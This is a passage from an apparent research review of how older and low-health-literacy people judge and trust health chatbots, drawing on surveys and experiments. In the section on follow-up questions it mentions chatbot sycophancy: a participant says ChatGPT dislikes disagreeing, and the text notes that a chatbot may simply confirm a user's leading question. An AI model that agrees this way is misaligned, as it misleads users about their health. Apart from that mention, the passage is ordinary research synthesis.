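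Lack of practice online is the most popular explanation, and it seems to affect how well people search. *Predictors of Accuracy on an Online Health Information Search Task* (Alger, Rahman and Schmitter-Edgecombe, 2026) found that age predicted accuracy even within a group of older adults, in line with earlier performance tests. It is less clear that lack of practice affects how well people judge what they find. Lyons and colleagues gave half the participants in one survey ten brief tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's judgement. If older people had been missing this knowledge, the tips should have helped them more than others, but there was no sign that they did. Ten tips may have been too few to make up for decades of difference in experience, and the survey did not measure digital literacy.

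### Age, generation, schooling and cognitive impairment

In these studies, as in literacy surveys, a difference between generations can look like an effect of age. Euronews (2019) notes that an early study of false news on Facebook could not determine whether older users shared more of it because of their age or because they had not grown up online. Someone who was 70 in 2016 was about 50 when the web became widespread. If the cause is lack of practice, the problem should shrink as people who have used the Internet since childhood grow old, but it should persist if the cause is declining memory.

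Differences in education can also be mistaken for effects of age. Feufel and Stahl's older searchers had less education and less web experience than the younger ones, so it is impossible to tell whether age, education or experience made them trust sites that agreed with them. Among Americans aged 50 and over, the odds of trusting online health information were about 2.5 times as high for college graduates as for people with a high-school education or less. In Chen's sample, scores on the Newest Vital Sign had no significant link with age, so the low scorers were not simply the older participants.

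Online experiments are unlikely to include many people with dementia. Sultan and colleagues' sample had an average age of 41, so their results mainly describe people who are not yet old. Pehlivanoglu et al. found weaker judgement among their very oldest participants, so good judgement at 60 may not last until 90. People with cognitive impairment may also use the Internet less for health questions as they age. In Bavaria, *Using Health Information Resources for People With Cognitive Impairment (digiDEM Bayern)* found that those aged 80 and over valued the Internet much less as a source of health information than those under 70 did, and valued family and friends slightly more. In practice, a relative may ask the chatbot on their behalf.

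### From a list of websites to a single answer

Some of these findings depend on how websites and search engines work. A chatbot can usually interpret a misspelling such as "lung caner", and its user doesn't have to choose between a cancer charity's site and a supplement seller's. That removes much of the difficulty faced by the readers in Pittsburgh, who did far better once someone had put them on a suitable page. But a chatbot can also blend a hospital's site and a commercial one into a single paragraph, which takes away a choice between sources that many older people make sensibly. In *Older Adults’ Experiences with Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), participants relied mainly on who had posted something and on fact-checking.

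Losing the source may do less harm than this suggests, at least for news headlines. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) analysed experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that showing a headline's source made no significant difference to how well people told true news from false. Even without a source, readers can judge whether a headline is plausible. The claim that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, which Ramos and Van Boven used, is surprising enough to make many people suspicious. But readers without pharmacy training may see nothing surprising about a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible answer.

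*Determinants of digital health literacy among older adult patients with chronic diseases* found that older patients became sceptical when online sources gave opposite answers to the same question. Someone who gets a single answer from a chatbot does not see such disagreement unless the chatbot mentions it.

People's general scepticism may depend partly on the format. Across the 40 countries, people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so they tended to doubt too much rather than too little. According to *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, they were more sceptical of headlines that came with a picture or looked like social media posts than of plain text. Chatbot replies are mostly plain text, and people have not spent years hearing that chatbots are full of fake news, as they have with Facebook. Older people might therefore be less cautious when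 reading a chatbot's answer than they were in the headline experiments.

The effects of memory and prior knowledge should carry over to chatbots more easily, because they do not depend on web pages. Repetition made even bare trivia statements more believable, so a false claim that a chatbot repeats over several conversations could also gain credibility. People who forget whether a claim came from an advertisement or a pharmacist could equally forget that it came from a chatbot. Readers who trust websites that agree with them will probably also trust a chatbot that agrees with them, especially if its training has made it inclined to agree.

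Older people's advantage in judging news headlines is less certain to carry over to health information. It seems to come largely from decades of following the news, which is little help in checking the dose of a new drug. A retired nurse might do well at both, but a retired political journalist might reject every false headline in an experiment and still not know whether the dose is right.

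## From weak evaluation skills to overreliance: the argument and its rivals

It is tempting to conclude from the research on websites that people who judge health information poorly will believe too much of what a chatbot tells them. Step by step, the argument is:

1. People with low health literacy, and some older people, judge health information less accurately than others do.
2. They use the same skill to judge a chatbot's answers.
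3. A chatbot removes cues that help people judge a web page, such as the author, the site and competing pages. It adds fluency, personal address and a single answer.
4. People who cannot test the content of an answer lean more on cues like these.
5. They therefore accept more wrong answers.

Some of these claims are weaker than they look, and the conclusion could be false even if the other four are true.

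### From judging websites to judging chatbots

The study with the fake AIDS cure is still the best evidence that people with low health literacy are worse at judging information. The experiments with news headlines suggest the opposite about older people. The argument's premise is therefore reasonable for people with low health literacy but doubtful for older people, except perhaps the very oldest.

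The lower trust that Diviani and colleagues found among less educated people is also awkward for anyone who expects them to overrely.

The clearest sign that skill helps people catch a chatbot's errors comes from a study outside health. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot answered each question first, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could question it further or look things up elsewhere. When the chatbot was wrong, each additional standard deviation of self-rated familiarity with AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. When it was right, familiarity made no clear difference. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if familiarity with AI helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the study did not test whether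 health knowledge has the same effect.

The evidence on health questions is thinner. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a survey of 487 people who had asked AI about their health. Those with higher eHealth literacy had a stronger intention to check the advice, but people who intend to check may still not know which answers need checking.

A more serious objection is that hardly anyone without medical training can test a health answer. People can decide whether a claim's source deserves trust or compare the claim with what they already know, but *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* argues that most know too little science to make that comparison accurately. If so, health literacy would help people spot answers that contradict themselves or common knowledge, but would hardly help them spot a plausible wrong dose.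 Consistent with this, Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found no link between trust in chatbot advice and either age or self-rated health literacy. However, only six of the 115 participants lacked confidence in their health literacy, so the study could easily have missed a link.

Skill with the technology may even increase the risk. Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026) argue in *Empowerment or disempowerment?* that older people with good digital skills consult chatbots more and so encounter more wrong advice, but are not necessarily better at recognising it.

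### What a chatbot removes and adds

| Cue | Web search | Chat answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The name of a site and sometimes an author | The same assistant every time, sometimes with links |
| Other views | Several pages, which may disagree | One answer, which may not mention any disagreement |
| Careless writing | Misspellings and capitals on some poor pages | Almost none, whether the answer is right or wrong |
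| Commercial motive | Often visible, as when a page sells a supplement | Hard to see if the answer draws on a seller's page |
| Manner | Written for any reader | Addressed to the user, and often friendly |
| Questions back | Rarely possible | The user can ask for simpler words or more detail |

Some of the cues that chat removes affect people's trust. *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* describes a randomised experiment in which readers trusted online health information less if it contained spelling mistakes or words in capitals. *Digital Health Communication Engagement Experiences of Older Adults in Community Contexts* reports that older people's trust in digital health services depends mainly on clinicians they know and on authoritative platforms, such as those a government endorses. A chatbot's answer has neither kind of backing unless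 the user follows it to a source.

In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) observed people moving between old and new cues. In 2024 they asked 27 adults in the north-eastern United States to think aloud while looking up health questions with Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Each participant asked whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression, then asked a question of their own. At the time, Google was just starting to put AI Overviews, computer-generated summaries, above its search results.

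About two-thirds of participants were concerned that ChatGPT did not cite any sources, and nobody ended a Google search at the AI Overview. Yet 23 of the 27 liked something about ChatGPT's format or speed, and 15 used information from AI tools to guide further searching, often while doubting the tools. One participant, whose own question was whether to take two antibiotics after skipping a dose, trusted ChatGPT less than the US National Institutes of Health website because ChatGPT showed no sources. The same participant found ChatGPT easy to read and would use it as a starting point. Participants also said they would check more carefully if the problem was serious.

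About half the participants trusted an answer more if it matched something they had already seen or heard, sometimes on another of the three tools. But a match between two tools is not independent verification if both draw on the same web pages, because they can repeat the same error.

These participants coped rather well with the loss of cues, but few resembled the older and low-literacy users the argument is about. Twenty were under 45, 20 had a university degree and only two were 75 or over. They also had a researcher beside them, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

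ChatGPT and AI Overviews have both added links since then. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that a chatbot can still misrepresent the pages it cites, which a user would discover only by opening them. In Yazan's experiment, the chatbot's answers included working links, but most participants who checked the answers went to other pages, and the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

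Removing the source may make little difference to users who were already ignoring it. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an experiment with 828 people who read about nutrition, found that readers often overlooked who had written a text and that knowing the source rarely changed their judgement. This fits the finding that people judge news headlines about equally well with and without a source. The conversational format could matter more. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people found information more credible in a conversation than as static text and were worse at spotting its errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that a single fluent, authoritative answer can make even a cautious user fixate on the first thing they read.

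Unlike a leaflet, a conversation also lets a user who doesn't understand an answer ask again. A participant in Wardle's study described questioning ChatGPT like a doctor, asking first about medication and then whether an appointment was necessary. For the 35-year-old father who reads with difficulty, a two-sentence spoken reply about his son's fever could be the first health advice he fully understands. That protects him from misreading a right answer but doesn't help him recognise a wrong one, which he may find more convincing because it is clear.

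Follow-up questions can expose an error if the second answer contradicts the first, but they can also hide one. Another participant had noticed that ChatGPT "really doesn't like disagreeing with people" and kept questions separate so that one would not influence the next. A user who asks "So it's just a pulled muscle, isn't it?" may get agreement and treat it as a second opinion.

### Manner and evidence in a voice assistant

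One experiment with older participants tested an assistant's manner separately from its evidence. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 Americans with an average age of 66 a series of illustrated scenes with sound. In each scene, a fictional voice assistant called Robin gave a reminder or an emergency alert to Arthur, an older man living alone, and then explained why.

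Each participant heard a warm, blunt, lively or reserved version of Robin. The synthetic voice and the facts stayed the same. When reminding Arthur about the rubbish, the warm Robin added "I thought a reminder now might be helpful", while the blunt one told him to "take it out now". Every participant also heard both kinds of evidence for each message, which were something Arthur had told Robin before and a current sensor reading.

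People who heard the warm Robin trusted it more than those who heard the blunt one, and said they would rely on it more. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the warm Robin would have the higher trust score about two times in three. The warm group did not rate Robin as more intelligent, although many intelligence scores were already near the top of the scale. Warmth seems to have increased trust without making Robin look more competent.

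The evidence Robin cited also affected participants' trust. In emergencies they trusted Robin more when it cited sensors, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but for routine reminders the kind of evidence made no clear difference. The preference for sensors in emergencies is sensible, because a sensor reading is better evidence of a fire than Arthur's earlier remarks. However, Robin's manner may have affected how much the evidence counted. Trust in the reserved Robin rose by 0.31 points when it cited sensors, while trust in the lively one hardly changed. A lively style might distract people from the evidence, or a reserved style might suit sensor readings better.

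Robin was never wrong, so participants could not overrely on it. The study had no neutral version of Robin, and participants called the blunt one "rude" and "condescending", so the gap in trust may show only that rudeness reduces trust. The study also had no younger group, so the results don't show whether older people are more sensitive to warmth than anyone else.

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth with wrong answers, though not with health questions or a mainly older sample. Half of their participants got a neutral chatbot, and the other half got one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The second group had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more inclined to accept any answer (acceptance bias) without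 much changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination).

### Who leans on such cues

The elaboration likelihood model is a standard psychological account of why people who cannot test an argument would judge it by its surface. In this model, people change their minds by one of two routes. On the central route they weigh the arguments, and on the peripheral route they rely on other cues, such as who is speaking. They are more likely to take the peripheral route if they lack the ability or motivation to weigh the arguments.

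Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Health Empowerment From the Perspective of Information Processing*, applied this model to 343 people who had looked up health information online before seeing a doctor. Among those with low health literacy, source credibility was more closely linked to how much they felt they had learned. The survey is less clear on whether people with high health literacy paid more attention to argument quality. All the answers were self-reports from a single questionnaire, so they cannot show that credibility made people feel they had learned more.

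This is decent support for the claim that less literate people rely on cues. But the cue they relied on was the source, which a chatbot often hides. Without it, they might judge answers by fluency and friendliness, as the argument assumes, or they might ask someone else. In a small clinical study, *Exploring Health Literacy in Individuals with Alcohol Addiction*, patients with limited health literacy were very unsure how to appraise health information and relied on someone else's opinion. Patients like these might show a chatbot's answer to the person they usually ask, or they might stop asking that person.

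People who know little about AI may also rely on it because it seems magical to them. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) offer this explanation in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, which reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. Most of the studies tested people's knowledge, which avoids the problems with self-ratings. The link held for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but reversed in one experiment for tasks that don't. Health questions could involve either kind of task, from comforting a frightened parent to explaining a cholesterol result, which looks more like calculation.

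People with lower AI literacy also thought AI was less capable and feared it more, so they might have looked like sceptics in a survey that asked about trust. People who are willing to use a chatbot may still not accept its errors.

### Poorer judgement with fewer accepted errors

Suppose Lena has low health literacy and a d' of 1, compared with 1.81 for Omar, the imaginary user who accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If she is as ready to accept answers as he is (a c of −0.38), she accepts 81% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, which is consistent with the argument. But if she is warier, with a c of 0.3, she accepts 58% of right answers and only 21% of wrong ones. She then makes the dangerous mistake of accepting a wrong answer less often than Omar, even though she is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but she also rejects 42% of the advice that would have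 helped her.

The argument therefore also requires that people with weak skills are not much more cautious than others. Low confidence might make them more cautious, but it might equally make them defer to the chatbot, since doubting their own judgement does not necessarily make them doubt the chatbot. In Yazan's experiment, less confident people agreed with wrong answers more often. However, participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have felt sure because they had already found the right answer elsewhere.

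By contrast, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot agreed with it much less, whether it was right or wrong. They caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers, much as the warier Lena does.

### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that **vulnerable users overrely** on conversational AI. Under this hypothesis, less literate people, and perhaps older people, accept more wrong answers because they are worse at judging answers and not cautious enough to compensate.

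Wary users may instead rely too little on AI, if less educated people's distrust of websites and older people's readiness to call a headline false carry over to chatbots. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, a study of health videos with computer-generated presenters, one older participant said, "Even real people lie, let alone AI." But other participants did not care whether a presenter was real as long as the advice made sense.

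Perhaps **everyone is equally miscalibrated**, because the answers are hard to judge and human attention is limited. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people short of time or mental capacity may accept a model's output unchecked even if they don't particularly trust it. Earlier research cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that people respond more to the consistency of a chatbot's answers than to their correctness. Yazan's participants were no more likely to consult a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted websites for all six questions and 63 for none, so most were following a habit.

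**Wary people may also avoid chatbots**, which would make older users more trusting than older people in general. Suppose that 20 of 100 older people are trusting and accept 60% of wrong answers, while the other 80 are wary and accept 20%. Together they accept 28%. If 15 of the trusting people and 10 of the wary ones use chatbots, those 25 users accept 44%. A researcher who studied only users would conclude that older people are easily misled, although most are not.

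Surveys disagree about who avoids conversational AI. Only 14% of the older people in a British survey used generative AI, and mistrust was one of the main barriers (*Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026)). But Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, found that Americans aged 50 and over with inadequate health literacy were more likely than others to have asked ChatGPT for medical advice. Some people also avoid it for reasons unrelated to trust. Older people who lack digital skills are less likely to look for health information at all, according to *Barriers and facilitators of health information seeking behavior among older adults*.

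The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts for less literate or older people compared with everyone else.

| Hypothesis | Use | Average trust | Discrimination | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users overrely | Similar or higher | Similar or higher | Lower | Less, even when the answer is wrong |
| Wary users underrely | Similar or somewhat lower | Lower | Similar or lower, with more right answers rejected | More, or rejection without checking |
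| Everyone is equally miscalibrated | Differs only with need and access | Similar | Equally poor | Equally haphazard |
| Wary people stay away | Lower | Lower in the whole group, higher among users | No particular difference | Less among users |

A survey of chatbot users that found high trust among older people would fit both the first hypothesis and the last. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show the same mix of right and wrong answers to chatbot users and non-users. If older non-users accepted far fewer wrong answers than older users, and older people as a whole did no worse than younger ones, the difference would lie in who chooses to use a chatbot.

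More than one hypothesis can be true at once. A user who reads with difficulty might believe too much of what a chatbot says, while an 80-year-old retired nurse might dismiss sound advice because a computer wrote it. A study that averaged across such users could find that neither age nor literacy affects trust.

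## Who asks chatbots about health, and how far they trust the answers

About a third of American adults ask chatbots about their health, and people over 65 are the least likely to do so. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The questionnaire listed eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, such as working out what is causing a symptom or deciding whether to see a doctor, and 34% of people gave at least one. The share was 44% among people under 30, 32% among those aged 50 to 64 and 17% among those 65 and over. It falls more after 65 than it does between the youngest group and the 50-to-64-year-olds, so a survey of "people over 50" mixes two rather different groups.

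Use of chatbots for health also rises with education, from 23% of people with a high-school education or less to 44% of those with a four-year degree. It varies even more with attitudes to AI, from 21% of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI to 60% of those who felt more excited.

KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found a similar total in February and March 2026, when 32% of adults said they had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. Some of the others probably read AI summaries in search results unintentionally, since more than two-thirds of adults had used a search engine for health questions.

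Older people may be catching up with younger people in using AI for health information. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found in October 2025 that 27% of adults had done so at least once. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports that nearly three in ten people aged 45 and over said they might do so, although four in ten of those aged 60 and over had not done so and did not plan to. A year later, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reported the biggest increases among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

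Health questions are common among older people who already use AI. AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, surveyed 1,031 people in that age group in February 2026. Of those who used AI, 41% had asked it a health question, 62% thought they were likely to in the next 12 months, and only 11% had shared a document such as a test result. Most respondents, whether or not they used AI, were uncomfortable with sharing their health information with an AI tool. The most common reason was that they would rather have a doctor explain their health, but almost as many worried that someone would share or sell the information. People who don't share their test results with a chatbot may therefore still believe its answers.

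### Do older people trust the answers?

Two University of Michigan polls seem to show distrust falling sharply within a year. In early 2024, 74% of people aged 50 and over said they would have very little or no trust in AI-generated health information. In the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*, from February 2025, 46% had very little or no trust in AI-generated information.

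However, the 2024 question was about health, while the 2025 question was about information in general. The subject alone can make a difference nearly as large as the 28 points between the two polls. In a single KFF poll in June 2024, 54% of adults trusted chatbots on practical tasks such as cooking, but only 29% trusted them on health. The 2025 Michigan poll also covered voice assistants such as Alexa, which may have made people think of timers and weather forecasts. Older people's trust may well have risen between the two polls, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures.

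The gap in trust between users and non-users is much clearer. In the 2025 Michigan poll, 70% of older people who had used AI had at least some trust in the information it generated, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. KFF's early 2026 poll of adults of all ages found a wider gap on health, with 69% of people who had used AI for their physical health trusting it at least "a fair amount" for reliable health information, compared with 18% of everyone else. But older users don't generally prefer AI to people. Among those who had used it for health information, 47% thought humans were better, 10% thought AI was better, and the rest saw no difference or weren't sure.

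A British survey found that older people were slightly more likely to trust chatbots about health. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 how far they trusted various sources on subjects such as health. About two-thirds of those asked about health trusted chatbots at least somewhat. The odds of trusting them were 1.14 times as high for each extra decade of age (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28) and 3.64 times as high for people who used a chatbot at least weekly.

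The age figure compares people who use chatbots about equally often, but older people use them less, which lowers their average trust. The table shows how the two effects can cancel out. The shares of weekly users and the 45% trust among younger people who aren't weekly users are invented, and the other figures follow from the British odds ratios.

| | Age 35 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use a chatbot at least weekly | 80% | 40% |
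| Weekly users who trust its health answers | 75% | 83% |
| Other people who trust its health answers | 45% | 58% |
| Whole age group | 69% | 68% |

A pollster who looked only at the bottom row would report that age makes no difference to trust. If the 75-year-olds used chatbots even less, they would appear to be the less trusting group overall, even though they are more trusting at each level of use.

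Accounting for chatbot use may also explain why findings on education disagree. In the 2024 Michigan poll, older people with less education and lower incomes trusted AI health information less, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*. In Britain, people with a degree seemed, if anything, to trust it less than people without one (odds ratio 0.72, just short of statistical significance). Graduates use chatbots more and users trust them more, so graduates look more trusting in a plain comparison than in a comparison of people who use chatbots equally often.

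### Confidence in spotting errors

In KFF's June 2024 poll, seven in ten people aged 65 and over were not confident that they could tell whether information from a chatbot was true or false. Lack of experience explains only part of this, since even among people who used AI, 41% of those aged 50 and over were confident, compared with 54% of younger users.

The closest newer figure for older people is from Michigan's 2025 poll, where half of those aged 50 and over were not confident they could tell when AI-generated information was wrong. KFF (2026) asked adults of all ages about health information from AI in May 2026, and 44% were not confident they could tell true from false. Confidence was still higher among younger people than older ones, and it was also higher among graduates and people on high incomes. KFF's overall figure in 2024 was 56%, but that question was about chatbot information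 in general, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Low confidence might be realistic, since health answers are hard to check, and the surveys did not test whether confident people were any better at checking them. Frequent users were also more confident. In May 2026, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly thought they could tell true from false, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Frequent users may have learned from practice, or they may not have noticed the errors they met.

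Some older people trust AI while doubting that they would notice its mistakes. Among the AI users in Michigan's 2025 poll, 70% had at least some trust in AI-generated information and 43% were not confident of spotting errors. Those shares total 113%, so between 13% and 43% of users were in both groups. These people need another source to check answers against, since they doubt they could spot errors themselves.

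### Seeing a doctor afterwards

In KFF's early 2026 poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other health professional. KFF also reports that 21% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share of people aged 30 and over. That comparison exaggerates the difference in users' behavior because young people are more likely to ask AI. Since 36% of adults under 30 had asked, about 58% of young users did not follow up (21 ÷ 36), compared with 42% of users of all ages.

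Older users therefore seem less likely than the youngest to rely on a chatbot alone, but this may have little to do with trust. Among people who had used AI for health, 38% of those under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. The young were also more than twice as likely to say they couldn't afford to see anyone. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with incomes under $40,000 a year. NORC's later survey found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. This could mean that people come to trust what is available to them, or that people who trust AI feel less need for a doctor.

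Following up is also a poor measure of verification. A woman who asks a chatbot about her cholesterol result the week before her annual check-up counts as having followed up, even if she never mentions the answer to her doctor. Someone who reads that dry skin needs a moisturiser and seeks no further advice counts as not having followed up, but probably didn't need to. In its May poll, KFF asked how often people went to a doctor or another source specifically to check what they had read, but the figures it reported are for social media.

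### Health literacy and use

People with low health literacy appear to use chatbots more than others, even though people with little education use them much less in Pew's survey. Reading Turchioe and colleagues recruited 574 Americans aged 50 and over through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Of the 112 whose answers indicated inadequate health literacy, 79% had used ChatGPT for medical information at least once, compared with 60% of those with adequate health literacy. After adjustment for age, education and other traits, the odds of having used it were 2.36 times as high in the group with inadequate health literacy, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.30 to 4.52.

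Yet in the same survey, 76% of people with graduate degrees used ChatGPT, compared with 50% of people with a high-school education or less (adjusted odds ratio 2.57). Both findings can be true because the effect of health literacy is measured among people with similar education, and the effect of education among people with similar health literacy. People with graduate degrees may find new software easier to learn, while people who struggle with medical information have more that needs explaining. Using education as a proxy for health literacy in this sample would have given the wrong direction for the effect of health literacy.

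The sample poorly represents older people in general. Participants had an average age of 58, and 93% went online more than once a day. Only 42, or about 7%, were 70 or over. Reading Turchioe and colleagues acknowledge that online volunteers may be more willing than others to try AI. The share with adequate health literacy is also unclear, since the text gives 71% but the table implies about 80%.

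Sampling like this could even reverse a finding. Suppose only people who are at ease online join such a website, and they make up 20% of older people with low health literacy and 70% of other older people. Suppose also that the survey's figures of 79% and 60% are right for people who are at ease online, and that 5% of people who are not at ease online use ChatGPT for health. Use among all older people would then be about 20% for those with low health literacy and 44% for the rest.

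An Australian survey with a better sample suggests that this has not happened, at least across adults of all ages. For *Use of ChatGPT to obtain health information in Australia, 2024* (2025), Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery questioned 2,034 adults in June 2024 from a panel that recruits people at random, including some without Internet access. They classed people as having low health literacy if they were no more than "somewhat" confident about filling in medical forms by themselves. About 17% of this group had asked ChatGPT a health question in the previous six months, compared with 9% of everyone else, according to the weighted counts in the survey's *Supplementary methods and results* (2025).

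Language may partly explain the link. People who spoke a language other than English at home were also more likely to use ChatGPT for health, and they could have found English medical forms hard to fill in for that reason alone. Ayre and colleagues did not adjust for language or age, and only 33 of the people who had used ChatGPT for health had low health literacy. The survey also provides little evidence about older users, because only nine participants aged 65 and over had used ChatGPT for health. Nearly a third of that age group had never heard of it.

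### Who asks the riskier questions

Ayre and colleagues counted a question as higher risk if people would normally need a clinician to answer it, such as what their symptoms mean or how to interpret a blood test. Of the people who had asked ChatGPT about health, 61% had asked at least one such question. The share was about the same among people with low health literacy (61%) and the rest (62%), but it was higher among those who spoke another language at home (73%) than among those who spoke English (55%). People who don't speak English at home face barriers to health care in Australia, so some of them may have nowhere easier to ask.

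Ayre and colleagues say there is no consensus on which questions count as "higher risk." The category includes asking whether to see a doctor, which is risky if the chatbot wrongly says no. But asking may also lead a reluctant person to an appointment.

Among people who had heard of ChatGPT but not yet tried it for health, older and less educated people were more open to asking it higher-risk health questions. Of those aged 65 and over, 31% would consider asking one in the next six months, compared with 14% of those aged 18 to 24. The figure was 29% for people who had not studied beyond secondary school and 19% for those with a postgraduate degree.

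Part of the age difference arises because many willing young people had already started, leaving the reluctant ones. Adding back people who had already asked a higher-risk question gives 22% of 18-to-24-year-olds and 33% of those aged 65 and over. Including people who had never heard of ChatGPT as well removes most of the remaining difference, lowering the figures to 21% for the younger group and 23% for the older one. Older people who know about ChatGPT may therefore be unusually willing, although their age group as a whole is not.

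### Different samples and different questions

The surveys give very different figures for how many older people ask AI about health, mostly because they asked different people different things.

| Survey | How it found people | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayre and colleagues, June 2024 | Random panel | ChatGPT for health in the past six months | 2% of people aged 65 and over |
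| National Poll on Healthy Aging, February 2025 | Random sample | Ever getting health information from a chatbot or voice assistant | 14% of people aged 50 and over |
| AARP, February 2026 | Random panel | Ever asking AI a health question | 41% of AI users aged 50 and over |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | Random panel | Ever using a chatbot for any of eight health reasons | 32% at ages 50 to 64, 17% at 65 and over |
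| Reading Turchioe and colleagues, published January 2026 | Volunteers on Prolific | Ever using ChatGPT for medical information | 63% of people aged 50 and over |

The survey year matters because use has grown fast. KFF found that the share of adults who use AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. But growth doesn't explain why the volunteers' 63% is about twice Pew's figure for people aged 50 to 64, because Pew's survey was the later one. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it interviews some members by telephone. Its sample is imperfect too, since only about 3% of the people it originally approached end up answering a given survey, but its members didn't join because they like doing things online.

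The British survey has the same weakness as the American one on Prolific. Of its participants, 93% had used a chatbot and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Enock and Margetts cite another 2026 survey in which only 58% of people in the UK had used a chatbot. People who answer online surveys for pay are also less typical of 75-year-olds than of 25-year-olds. The finding that trust rises with age may therefore apply to older people who are comfortable online but offer little evidence about the rest.

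Question wording may explain why education matters more in some surveys than in others. Pew counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for health, and graduates were almost twice as likely to have done so as people with a high-school education or less. In its May 2026 poll, KFF counted only people who used one for health at least monthly, and found about three in ten at every level of education. Perhaps more graduates have tried it once or twice, while people with less schooling who take it up are more likely to make it a habit, which would expose them to more wrong answers.

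### What the surveys imply about the four hypotheses

For older people, the surveys best fit the hypothesis that wary people avoid chatbots. People over 65 use chatbots less, older Americans as a group are doubtful about AI health information, and those who use AI trust it far more than those who don't. The hypothesis also fits the British finding that, among people who use chatbots equally often, older people are slightly more trusting than younger ones.

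But the gap between users and non-users may also exist because people come to trust chatbots by using them. Researchers can't distinguish the two causes with a survey taken at one moment. With use now rising among people over 45, they could question the same people before and after they start. Average trust among older users should fall as wary newcomers join, if those newcomers stay wary. If it holds steady or rises, use is probably building trust.

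People with low health literacy don't fit this hypothesis, because they used ChatGPT more in both surveys that measured health literacy. This could mean that vulnerable users overrely on chatbots, but it could equally mean that they use them sensibly, since someone who can't follow a hospital letter has good reason to ask for it in plain words. Reading Turchioe and colleagues did not report trust, and Ayre and colleagues reported only that users' trust averaged 3.1 out of 5, or about "somewhat".

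It is harder to tell from surveys whether wary users rely on AI too little and whether everyone is equally miscalibrated, because someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI may still accept its answers.

None of these surveys measures calibration, because none records whether the answers people received were right. In Pew's survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but people can also find a wrong answer helpful if it reassures them.

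Surveys that cover several subjects come a little closer to measuring calibration, since they show whether people trust chatbots more on some subjects than on others. In 2024, Americans trusted them far more on cooking than on health, and people in Britain trusted them less on relationships than on health or the law. Neither survey compared those differences with the chatbots' accuracy on each subject. Researchers could measure calibration more directly by asking people to share the last health answer they received and say how far they trusted it, then having doctors judge the answer. This method would miss people who had deleted the conversation or didn't want to share it, and AARP's figures suggest that many older people would be among them.

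## Experiments on accepting wrong advice

Experiments can measure whether people accept wrong advice in a way surveys can't, because researchers supply the answers and can make some of them wrong. Psychologists tested older adults this way long before chatbots, using automated aids that gave imperfect advice about medicines, luggage and driving.

### A diabetes app that was wrong a third of the time

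Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, came closest to testing a health chatbot. They recruited 45 students aged 18 to 26 and 45 people aged 64 to 83. None had diabetes, and all had to imagine that they had just been diagnosed with it. Each person answered 30 multiple-choice questions about managing the disease. A third of the participants worked alone, and the rest had a mock smartphone app that suggested an answer. The app showed half of its users a picture of gears with the suggestion and the other half a photograph of a smiling young doctor.

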